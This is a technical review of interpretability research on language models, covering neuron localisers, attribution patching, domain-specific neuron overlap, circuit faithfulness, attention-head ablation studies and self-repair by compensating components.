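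A localiser finds units that respond to a task, but those units may not be necessary for doing it. When a story mentions what Alice believes, many units will respond just because the text is about a person. If later blocks don't use that information to answer the question, silencing the units won't change the answer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues could test this because they studied so many constructions. For some, the localiser chose nearly the same units from both halves of the sentence pairs, while for others the overlap was only 63%. The constructions with the most consistent units did not show larger losses when the researchers silenced those units.

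A model can also need a unit that the contrast misses. Comparing beliefs with photographs cancels out whatever the two tasks share. If a model handles both by keeping track of outdated records, the units that do this will respond equally to both and get a *t* near zero. The localiser would then select units that respond to incidental differences, such as words about people, and might put the important units in the control group. Sahin and colleagues found that many of the same attention heads do serve both tasks. Brain studies have the same limitation, but researchers can scan a healthy person's whole brain and can rarely choose which parts to damage. In a model they can silence any unit, so they have less reason to select units by response. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

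A neuron's strong response to a concept doesn't show that activating it is enough to produce that concept either. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) took the neurons that responded most selectively to a concept, such as Paris. Holding one of them at a fixed activation made the model's text worse without turning it to the concept. Adding a pattern spread across many units did turn the text to the concept, and a neutral story drifted towards the Eiffel Tower. Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity also came from choosing the most selective ones. In a representative model, the gap between their responses to the concept and to other material shrank from about 6 standard deviations to 2 on new examples.

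Dropping the contrast doesn't solve the problem. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used another brain-imaging technique, independent component analysis, which looks for groups of elements whose activity rises and falls together. Masking some groups that contained less than 2% of the elements impaired the models generally. In GPT-2, most of the groups also recurred across news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, as we would expect if they serve many tasks.

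### Models trained to have regions

Ten stories may be enough to locate a region in a brain partly because neighbouring cells respond alike. A real region then shows up as a patch that researchers can average over, whereas chance responses are more scattered. The units of an ordinary transformer have no such layout, so researchers have to test each one separately.

Some researchers train models whose units have a spatial layout. *Topoformer* (2025) does this by connecting units mainly to their neighbours, and *TopoLM* (2024) by adding a term to the training loss that makes neighbouring units respond alike. TopoLM developed a language system and separate clusters for nouns and verbs, resembling those in brain scans. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) extended TopoLM's approach to images, sound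 and text. Its model, Topo-Omni, is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B whose units lie on a single flat sheet.

The usual localisers found clusters in Topo-Omni for language, demanding tasks and theory of mind. A cluster's selectivity is the difference, in standard deviations, between its responses to the two kinds of stimuli its localiser compares. It was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for demanding tasks and only 0.15 for theory of mind. If the responses follow a bell curve, the theory-of-mind cluster responds more strongly to a randomly chosen belief question than to a randomly chosen photograph question about 54% of the time. The language cluster responds more strongly to sentences than to made-up words about 84% of the time.

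Because the training rewarded clustering, these clusters are not evidence that ordinary models contain similar regions, but they do make cleaner experiments possible. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the part of Topo-Omni that processes images almost completely stopped the model from identifying faces, but it could still identify bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost intact. Activating 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every image. The reported interventions were on visual categories, so they don't show whether any answer about beliefs depends on the theory-of-mind cluster.

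## Comparing the neurons that many tasks depend on

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how strongly they respond to a task. Doing this for 46 tasks let them check whether different tests of one ability depend on the same neurons and whether other abilities depend on different ones. They conclude that language models separate language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, much as the brain does. Their evidence is good for language and formal reasoning but weakest for social reasoning, the category in which they include beliefs.

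### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

Patching neurons one at a time requires running the model again for each neuron, and Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models in the study, has 2.3 million neurons. Han and colleagues instead used attribution patching, a faster approximation that Neel Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*.

It starts from two prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Neuron *i* gets the score

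*sᵢ* = (*zᵢ* − *zᵢ*′) × *gᵢ*

where *zᵢ* is its activation on the original prompt and *zᵢ*′ its activation on the alternative. The gradient *gᵢ* is how fast the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" rises as the neuron's activation rises. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all the neurons together.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and its gradient is 0.3. Its score is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so replacing its value in the singular sentence with its plural value should shift the balance towards "are" by about 0.45 logits. A neuron with a much larger difference in activation but a gradient of zero would score zero, since the choice of verb doesn't depend on it, though a localiser could easily select it.

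The estimate assumes that the gradient stays at 0.3 from 0.5 to 2.0. If it falls steadily to zero over that range, the real shift is 0.225 logits, half the estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of this kind of error to non-linear steps later in the network, which makes it hard to predict from the neuron alone. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause the method to miss important components. Still, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that a version of the method identified circuits better than an automated search that used real patching.

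Han and colleagues also patched the selected neurons to measure their effect directly. This would reveal neurons selected by mistake, but not important neurons that the estimate missed.

### The tasks and how much they share

Eight of the tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, here meaning arithmetic, logic and short pieces of computer code. Nine are about the physical world, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine are about people. The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues used only pairs where a model answered both prompts correctly, and they left a task out for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of pairs (guessing would give 25%). This avoided trying to locate an ability that a small model barely has.

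For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the 0.1% of the model's feed-forward neurons with the highest totals, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They compared two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

The average index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. In a model with two million neurons, each task has 2,000 selected neurons. An index of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 458 of them, because 458 / (2,000 + 2,000 − 458) = 0.129. An index of 3.0% means that they share about 116. Two random selections would share about 2.

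A task shares far more neurons with tasks in its own domain than with tasks in other domains, but more than three-quarters of its neurons differ from those of a typical task in the same domain. Tasks in different domains still share almost sixty times as many neurons as expected by chance, so the selected neurons do not form cleanly separated modules.

The grouping is still clear enough that an algorithm can recover it without being told the domains. When Han and colleagues had an algorithm sort the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late blocks, so the domains differ mainly in which neurons they use, not in which layers. Only the language neurons are also common in the early blocks.

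### Disturbing one task with another task's neurons

Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons selected for one task matter to another by changing those neurons while the model did the second task. For instance, they might run the model on "The keys on the table" but give only the neurons selected for addition the activations they would have had after "The key on the table". If the choice of verb depends on these neurons, the model should become more likely to continue with "is".

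Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Neurons from another domain are a stricter comparison than random neurons because they also matter for some tasks. The table gives the drop in accuracy by domain.

| Domain | Loss on its tasks from neurons of other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains' tasks from its neurons | Loss on its tasks from other domains' neurons |
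|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a double dissociation, with large losses inside each domain and very small ones outside it. But the average within-domain loss of 25.9 points overstates the overall pattern, because formal reasoning has 20 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If the four domains count equally, the average loss is 19.1 points.

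The effect is smallest for social reasoning. Disabling neurons from other social tasks lowers a social task's score by 7.9 points, about twice the drop from disabling neurons from other domains. Han and colleagues write that the pattern holds in each domain, and the direction is the same in all four. But their supplement shows that the differences for social reasoning are not statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146). Social tasks do share significantly more neurons with each other (8.6%) than with tasks in other domains (3.0%), so there is better evidence that they share neurons than that the shared neurons matter for performance.

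The type of ablation also affects how to interpret these losses. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative prompt removes its original contribution and adds evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried replacing the neurons' activations with averages, which only removes their contribution, and the losses within domains were much smaller.

| Domain | Value from the alternative prompt | Average value | Zero |
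|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With average values, the losses within each domain were still larger than the losses outside it, which were one point or less, so the effect was still selective. But a model that loses under two points on social tasks without these neurons can't depend on them much. The neurons carry information that can change the answer, but the model does almost as well without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. Swapping in misleading values is therefore good evidence that the neurons are involved, but poor evidence that they are necessary.

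Han and colleagues give one example of how the damage affects ordinary writing. This time they set the top 5% of a domain's neurons to zero, then asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without the language neurons, the model still explained correctly that the heated band would pull back less strongly, but it made grammatical mistakes. When they removed the physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote fluently but incorrectly claimed that the heated band would return more closely to its original length.

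### The belief task

Only one of the nine social tasks is about beliefs. The others are about emotions, goals, relationships and whether an action is appropriate or moral. In the belief task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle inside. The model has to choose between "Ali believes that the candle is in the bakery" and "Ali doubts that the candle is in the bakery". In the alternative version, Ali sees the candle outside, and the second sentence is correct.

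This is not a false-belief task, because Ali always sees where the candle really is. A model could answer every question by checking whether "inside" fits with "in the bakery", then choosing "believes" if it does and "doubts" if it doesn't. This doesn't require keeping a record of what Ali knows separate from what is true. There is also no matching photograph task.

Having only one belief task also limits what the ablations can show. Han and colleagues did not test how ablating a task's neurons affected that same task, since a loss there would be no surprise. They tested the effect of ablating the belief neurons on tasks about emotions or manners, but never on a second belief task. If belief reasoning had a compact set of neurons used for nothing else, the results would look like a lack of sharing within the social domain. The small social effect is therefore compatible with a dedicated mechanism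 for beliefs or with no mechanism at all.

### Could the tasks just look alike?

Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. The overlap in neurons might come from these words rather than from the reasoning.

Han and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that does well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models, and it fell to 1.6 when they left out the language tasks. They argue that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words, so its neurons should have grouped the same way if those meanings were enough to produce the pattern. This is some evidence against that explanation, but GPT-2 represents meanings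 less well than a model hundreds of times its size, and it often favoured the same answer for both prompts in a pair.

They also measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways, and clustered the tasks by each measure. The clusters that best matched the four domains came from SBERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. These clusters scored 0.39, half the score for neuron overlap. After they controlled for prompt similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap, by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with the three simpler measures but only 0.14 with SBERT. Similar prompts seem to account for a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

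Shared format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third case to complete. Several arithmetic tasks are the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. The social tasks come in at least three formats, which might be one reason they overlap less. Format is more of a concern because neurons are scored at the last token before the answer, where a model prepares the kind of word it is about to write. Three of the social tasks use a template like the physical one, with two solved examples. If they share more neurons with the physical tasks than with the other social tasks, format matters more than domain.

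The domains are partly guesses, because Han and colleagues assigned each task to the brain network they expected it to use. They note that nobody has tested many of the tasks in a brain scanner. The most convincing match with the brain is that arithmetic and code share neurons in the model, just as both use the multiple-demand network in people. But both kinds of task also contain numbers and symbols, which might explain the overlap.

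Changing the cut-off affects the results more than any of these controls does. The next table gives the average overlap across the six models, and the losses in Qwen2.5-32B with the four domains counted equally. The size of the selection determines the values in the random column.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap if random | Loss within domains | Loss on other domains |
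|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains is significant at every cut-off, but it is concentrated in the neurons with the highest scores. At 5%, two tasks from different domains share four times as many neurons as expected by chance, nearly as many as two tasks from the same domain. The extra neurons included at this cut-off also affect performance, since changing them more than doubles the loss within domains. A task therefore depends on a few neurons that are fairly specific to its domain and many more that are not.

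None of these selections includes attention heads, so they would miss any specialised heads that retrieve what Ali saw from earlier in the story. Feed-forward neurons can't do this. Han and colleagues also didn't test whether the selected neurons are enough on their own.

### Circuits that can do the task alone

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) did select for sufficiency. They studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B. Five of their tasks test linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Another five test the use of language to reason or recall facts, such as remembering which box holds an apple. They left out social reasoning because the models were poor at it.

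Hanna and colleagues selected connections between components, not neurons. They scored each connection with a more accurate form of attribution patching, which measures the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Then they added the highest-scoring connections until the circuit could do most of the task alone, with every other connection carrying activations from the alternative prompt. They measured this as faithfulness:

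*F* = (*m_C* − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

Here *m* is the intact model's performance, *m_C* is its performance when only the circuit works normally, and *m*₀ is its performance when no part does. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits in the intact model, leads by 3.8 when only the circuit works normally, and trails by 3 when every part carries the wrong activations. Then *F* is (3.8 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.85, the level that Hanna and colleagues required.

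The circuits were small, averaging from 0.7% to 3% of all connections, and did not group clearly by type of task. The median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.15 between two tasks of linguistic form, 0.11 between two tasks of language use, and 0.11 between one task of each type. The circuits for three tasks about keeping track of people or objects overlapped more, with an average index of 0.27.

Every feed-forward layer of a model appeared in all of its circuits, and most of the connections common to all the tasks ran from one feed-forward layer to another. Removing this common part at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered their median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the circuits also overlap outside it.

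A clearer division appeared when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two tasks of linguistic form and 0.14 between two tasks of language use. Between the two types, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The higher scores within each type suggest a separation, but all the scores are low. A circuit that recovers 85% of the performance on its own task typically recovers only 11% to 14% on another task of the same type, which is hard to reconcile with each type having one reusable module.

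The circuits also take up much more of the model when they are built from whole components. To reach 85%, Hanna and colleagues needed about a quarter of the attention heads and feed-forward layers. This figure exaggerates how much of the model the task requires, because including a component means including everything it does. Even so, it shows that a small set of influential neurons can fall far short of what is needed to do the task.

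The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. When Han and colleagues selected 5% of neurons, overlap within domains was 1.4 times the overlap across them. The ratio in Hanna and colleagues' circuits was about the same (0.15 to 0.11). The studies compare different components, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it would make sense if the neurons with the largest effects tend to serve one domain, while a working circuit also needs many components with smaller effects that serve several.

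### Agreement is a special case

The choice of tasks probably also explains some of the difference. Five of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study test agreement, such as "this hat" against "these hats" or "the key is" against "the keys are". Agreement is unusual. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a localiser to select the top 1% of units for each of 67 grammatical constructions, and measured how many of those units the constructions share. Overlap here is the percentage of units selected for one construction that are also selected for another, so chance would give 1%.

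On average, two constructions that test agreement between a determiner and a noun shared 68.9% of their units. The average was 40.3% for subject-verb agreement and 23.1% for agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Constructions from two different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement constructions shared only 6% to 8% with other grammar. Within most other categories, constructions shared far fewer units. Those that test quantifiers shared only 2.1% with each other, less than they shared with the rest of grammar. No model had a unit that was selected for all 67 constructions.

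If this carries over to feed-forward neurons in larger models, the strong result for language in Han and colleagues' study may mostly reflect grammatical agreement, and a broader set of grammatical tasks could have produced a much weaker result. The overlap found in a domain, including social reasoning, depends on which tasks researchers choose to represent it.

The overlap in units also depends on which languages are compared. In Gemma-3-4B, agreement constructions in Russian and English shared 10.0% of their units, while those in Chinese and English shared 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.8%, while Tamil and Breton shared none. A single module for the abstract rule would have produced more overlap between distant languages.

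It is less certain how specific the units are to agreement. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others that made the sentence odd but kept it grammatical. The units that responded to these odd words overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, only slightly less than some pairs of agreement types overlap with each other. Some of the shared units may respond to anything unexpected.

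The evidence that the models need these units also depends on the method. Setting the selected 1% of units to zero lowered performance by about 6 points more than setting a random 1% to zero. Using average activations instead of zeros reduced this difference to 2.1 points (7.9 against 5.8), and setting 5% of units to zero reduced it to 2.5 points (15.2 against 12.7). Kryvosheieva and colleagues didn't test whether the units shared by two kinds of agreement are the ones that matter for both.

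Low overlap between units does not prove that mechanisms are separate either. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found only 13.2% overlap among constructions with a filler and a gap, as in "what did she buy", where "what" belongs after "buy". But *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used activation patching and reports that such constructions share a highly localised mechanism in the early to middle layers. It found no shared mechanism for words such as "ever" and "any", which usually need a negative or a question.

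## Removing attention heads

Han and colleagues' selections left out attention heads, which fetch information from earlier words. Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 heads, so researchers can feasibly test what each one contributes. Bair and colleagues report that removing five heads can ruin a model's performance at mathematics while leaving its scores on general tests almost unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads contain about 6.6 million weights, or 0.08% of the model.

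### Removing heads in random groups

The obvious search removes each head in turn, keeps the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeats the process with the rest. Choosing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes about 5,120 tests. Bair and colleagues instead remove random groups of heads and use a regression to estimate how much each head contributed. The regression finds the effects *x* that minimise

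(1/2*M*) Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *β*₀ − Σⱼ *Φᵢⱼxⱼ*)² + *λ* Σⱼ |*xⱼ*|

Here *M* is the number of tests, *yᵢ* is the model's accuracy in test *i*, and *Φᵢⱼ* is 1 if that test removed head *j* and 0 if it didn't. *β*₀ is the accuracy with every head in place, and *xⱼ* is the change in accuracy from removing head *j*. The first term penalises effects that don't match the measured accuracies. The second penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. *λ* sets the strength of this second penalty. Statisticians call this regression the lasso. Using it to recover a few large effects from a small number of combined measurements is a form of compressed sensing.

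Suppose a model has six heads, A to F, and an accuracy of 80%. An experimenter runs four tests.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% |
| A, D, E | 50% |
| B, D, F | 80% |
| C, E, F | 80% |

Four results can't determine six effects. Perhaps removing A lowers the score by 30 points and removing any other head does nothing. But the results would be the same if removing B, C, D and E lowered the score by 15 points each and removing F raised it by 30. The lasso returns the first explanation because the sizes of its effects add up to 30 points rather than 90. This is the right choice only if few heads matter, an assumption the method requires.

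Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests to find the attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses to solve GSM8K mathematics problems. Each test removed about 20 heads and scored the model on 100 problems, so each head was removed in about two tests. In one comparison, removing the five heads this search found lowered the model's score by 48.4 points, while removing the five found by the full search, which removes heads one at a time, lowered it by 55.4.

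The regression also assumes that the effects of separate heads add up. If two heads can each do the same job, accuracy falls only when both are removed in the same test. With these settings, a given pair would be removed together in fewer than one search in twenty, so the method would usually miss both heads.

### What the models lost

The next table shows accuracy before and after removing the five heads selected for mathematics (GSM8K) or for programming (MBPP). The general score is the average across four other tests.

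| Model | GSM8K | Change in general score | MBPP | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | −1.0 | 32.2 → 25.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | −1.3 | 46.2 → 35.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | −1.0 | 58.4 → 46.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | −0.7 | 53.6 → 4.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | −1.0 | 37.6 → 2.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | −0.2 | 36.0 → 0.0 | −2.2 |

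The largest loss in mathematics was 60.5 points, in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by only 6 points on average and its score on every other test by less than 3. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros caused nearly as large a loss (36 points versus 41), so the loss isn't only an effect of using unnatural zeros.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads selected with one dataset also matter for others. Removing those selected with GSM8K lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of bare sums, by 60 points, and removing those selected with Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37 points. Bair and colleagues score Arithmetic from the probabilities the model gives to answers, without asking for a written solution, so the model must have lost more than the ability to write out its working.

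Smaller models show less transfer. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered Arithmetic by only 2 points, so these heads probably help with a part of word problems other than the sums. Removing the MBPP heads lowered scores on HumanEval, another programming test, by about 16 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 4 and 2 points in the two smaller Llama models.

The evidence for specificity is weaker than the general scores suggest because, as in Christ and colleagues' experiment, the target tasks require written answers, whereas the general tests require only a choice. For example, removing one head in Qwen-2.5-14B lowers the general score by only 1.9 points, but lowers the mathematics score by about 20 points and the programming score by about 45. The detailed results include the effect of removing each set of heads only on its own kind of task and on the general tests, so they can't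 establish a double dissociation between mathematics and programming.

The scores may also depend on whether a model's output has the expected form. Qwen-2.5-14B is the largest of the three Qwen models, yet it has the lowest score on both GSM8K and MBPP before any heads are removed. Its drop to zero on MBPP might mean that it stopped writing programs in a form the test accepts.

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, because they lose more points. But the Llama models lose a smaller share of their GSM8K score as they get larger (69%, 62% and 52%), and the Qwen models show no consistent trend.

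They also looked for heads involved in rhyming and swearing. Removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of swear words it produced by 82%. The test has only twelve prompts, half of which they also used for the search. Counting swear words also can't show whether the model has lost the words or still has them but is less likely to print them.

### Two heads that fetch numbers

Two heads account for most of the loss in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing head 21 in block 16 and head 13 in block 15 (counting from zero) lowers its GSM8K score by about 35 points. These two are reliable, but the others in the top five depend on the search. On average, a third of the top five from a search with 100 tests matched the top five found by removing heads one at a time, and just over half matched with 300 tests. Randomly chosen heads would almost never match.

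Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already worked out what these two heads do in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Given "226 − 68 =", the model has to produce the answer at the equals sign. From that position, the head in block 16 attends to the first number, the head in block 15 attends to the second, and a head in block 2 attends to the minus sign. Each head copies what it attends to into the equals sign's position. When the researchers stopped earlier words from influencing the positions these heads read, the results didn't change, so each head seems to carry only the number or sign itself.

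Feed-forward neurons, mostly in the second half of the model, then produce the answer. One of them responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to other patterns, and together they give 158 the highest score. The "mathematics heads" supply the numbers that these neurons use in the calculation, so removing the heads leaves the neurons intact but without their input. A large drop in accuracy identifies something an ability depends on, but most of the computation may happen far from it.

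This helps explain why these heads perform poorly when Bair and colleagues keep them and disable most of the others. Nikankin and colleagues recovered most of the performance with a few heads, but they also kept every feed-forward layer. With six heads working normally and the rest fixed at their average outputs, the model recovered 97% of its performance on addition. On multiplication, it took 20 heads to reach 90%.

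Those feed-forward layers hold most of the model's weights, but about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic problems written without words that the model could already solve. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. A word problem would also require components that process the text and determine which calculation is needed.

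### Heads that look specialised

The search also found a few heads, mostly in the first two blocks, that matter for many tasks. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and left them out of the task-specific sets. This is partly why the general scores in the table fell so little.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head 29 in block 1 lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to about 1%, both programming scores to zero, and the MMLU exam score by 45 points. On mathematics problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its working. On MBPP, it wrote a function that checks for prime numbers, regardless of the task. As with the super weights, testing only one of these abilities would make the head look specialised.

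Removing this head barely affected rhyming or swearing, so even "universal" is a little too strong. Another head in the same block was just as important for arithmetic, but removing it left MMLU unchanged. A third head, in block 0, attends almost entirely to the first token, so it may help maintain attention sinks.

Smaller Llama models have attention heads that seem to handle the multiple-choice format. Bair and colleagues found these heads while using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing a single head from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its biology score from 64.5% to 23.4% and its MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%. Both scores fell to about the 25% expected from guessing, so the model appears to have lost almost all the knowledge these tests cover.

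But its score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, didn't fall, and its GSM8K score fell by only 1.3 points. This is probably because standard testing software scores MMLU and WMDP by the letter the model picks, but scores ARC by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. The model may have kept its knowledge of biology and lost only the ability to pick a letter. If a developer removed this head to make the model safer, the removal would look successful on the test, but the model might still answer the same questions in ordinary sentences.

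Removing the five heads selected for dangerous biology from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score only from 72.5% to 72.0%, so this search found no small set of heads that the model's biology answers depend on.

### Removing heads can improve a model

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal raises accuracy. They studied three models of about 3 billion parameters on four tasks: arithmetic, programming, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag). For each model and task, they removed each head on its own and kept the ten whose removal helped accuracy most. They then tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three of those ten, and tested the best combination on questions they had not used in the search.

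Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose the most, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points in arithmetic and 5.2 in programming. The other nine gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points, and the smallest programming gain was eight problems out of 500. But if the removals had no effect, all twelve scores would rise only about once in 4,000 attempts.

The cause is unclear. The removed heads may serve some other task and interfere with this one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model. Or, at least on BoolQ, a head may push the model towards "yes" or "no", so removing it corrects a bias without improving how the model reads the passage. The researchers also haven't established whether a different sample of search questions would lead to the same heads.

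These gains make it harder to infer where an ability lies from a change in accuracy. SmolLM3 got 70.4% of the sums right when intact and 83.5% after the heads were removed, so the original score understated the arithmetic that the rest of the model could do. Accuracy measures the combined effect of components that help and components that interfere, and removing a head shows how that effect changes when the other components stay the same. The same head might help on one set of questions and hurt on another.

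### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a component, later components often compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual sentences. When they removed middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit. A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the component is unimportant.

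Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair when single heads are removed. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right answer's logit without going through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The paper reports self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overshot and the prediction improved, which is another way removing a head can raise accuracy.

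Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the right answer's logit is 15, enlarging it by 2% adds 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may explain about 30% of self-repair.

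A single ablation can understate the importance of the heads it removes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Removing them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

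Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then picking out the heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It is less reliable on other mechanisms. Its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

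Compensation can be almost complete. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will come next. Removing the five strongest destroyed only 4.7% of the model's gain on repeated sequences in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97% of the gain, while removing 443 of the other heads destroyed 3%. The whole group isn't indispensable, though, since removing a set that included only half of its heads destroyed 90.5%.

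### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that the compensating components, or "backup" heads, already push against the main components in the intact model, rather than becoming active only when another head fails. When an experimenter removes a main component, this opposition weakens, so the loss is smaller than expected.

They tested this on four models that had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the lead of the right verdict over the wrong one. The researchers varied the strength *λ* of the signal from these neurons, where 1 is its normal value, 0 carries no information about which verdict is right, and −1 is its value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict:

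*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*

The constant *own* is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and *γ* is the component's response to them. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, which counts against the right verdict. At *λ* = 0, it contributes +1. The right verdict gains 3 logits from this component, although *own* and *γ* haven't changed.

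Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the main neurons, and 52 of those opposed them in this way. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could test ten heads on the task with names. Seven followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The results of Gong and colleagues also fit this pattern, since their backups contributed 0.57 logits before any removal and more with each main head removed. A gradual response looks more like a counterweight than a switch. But the evidence from larger models comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose components that write words related to truth or falsity.

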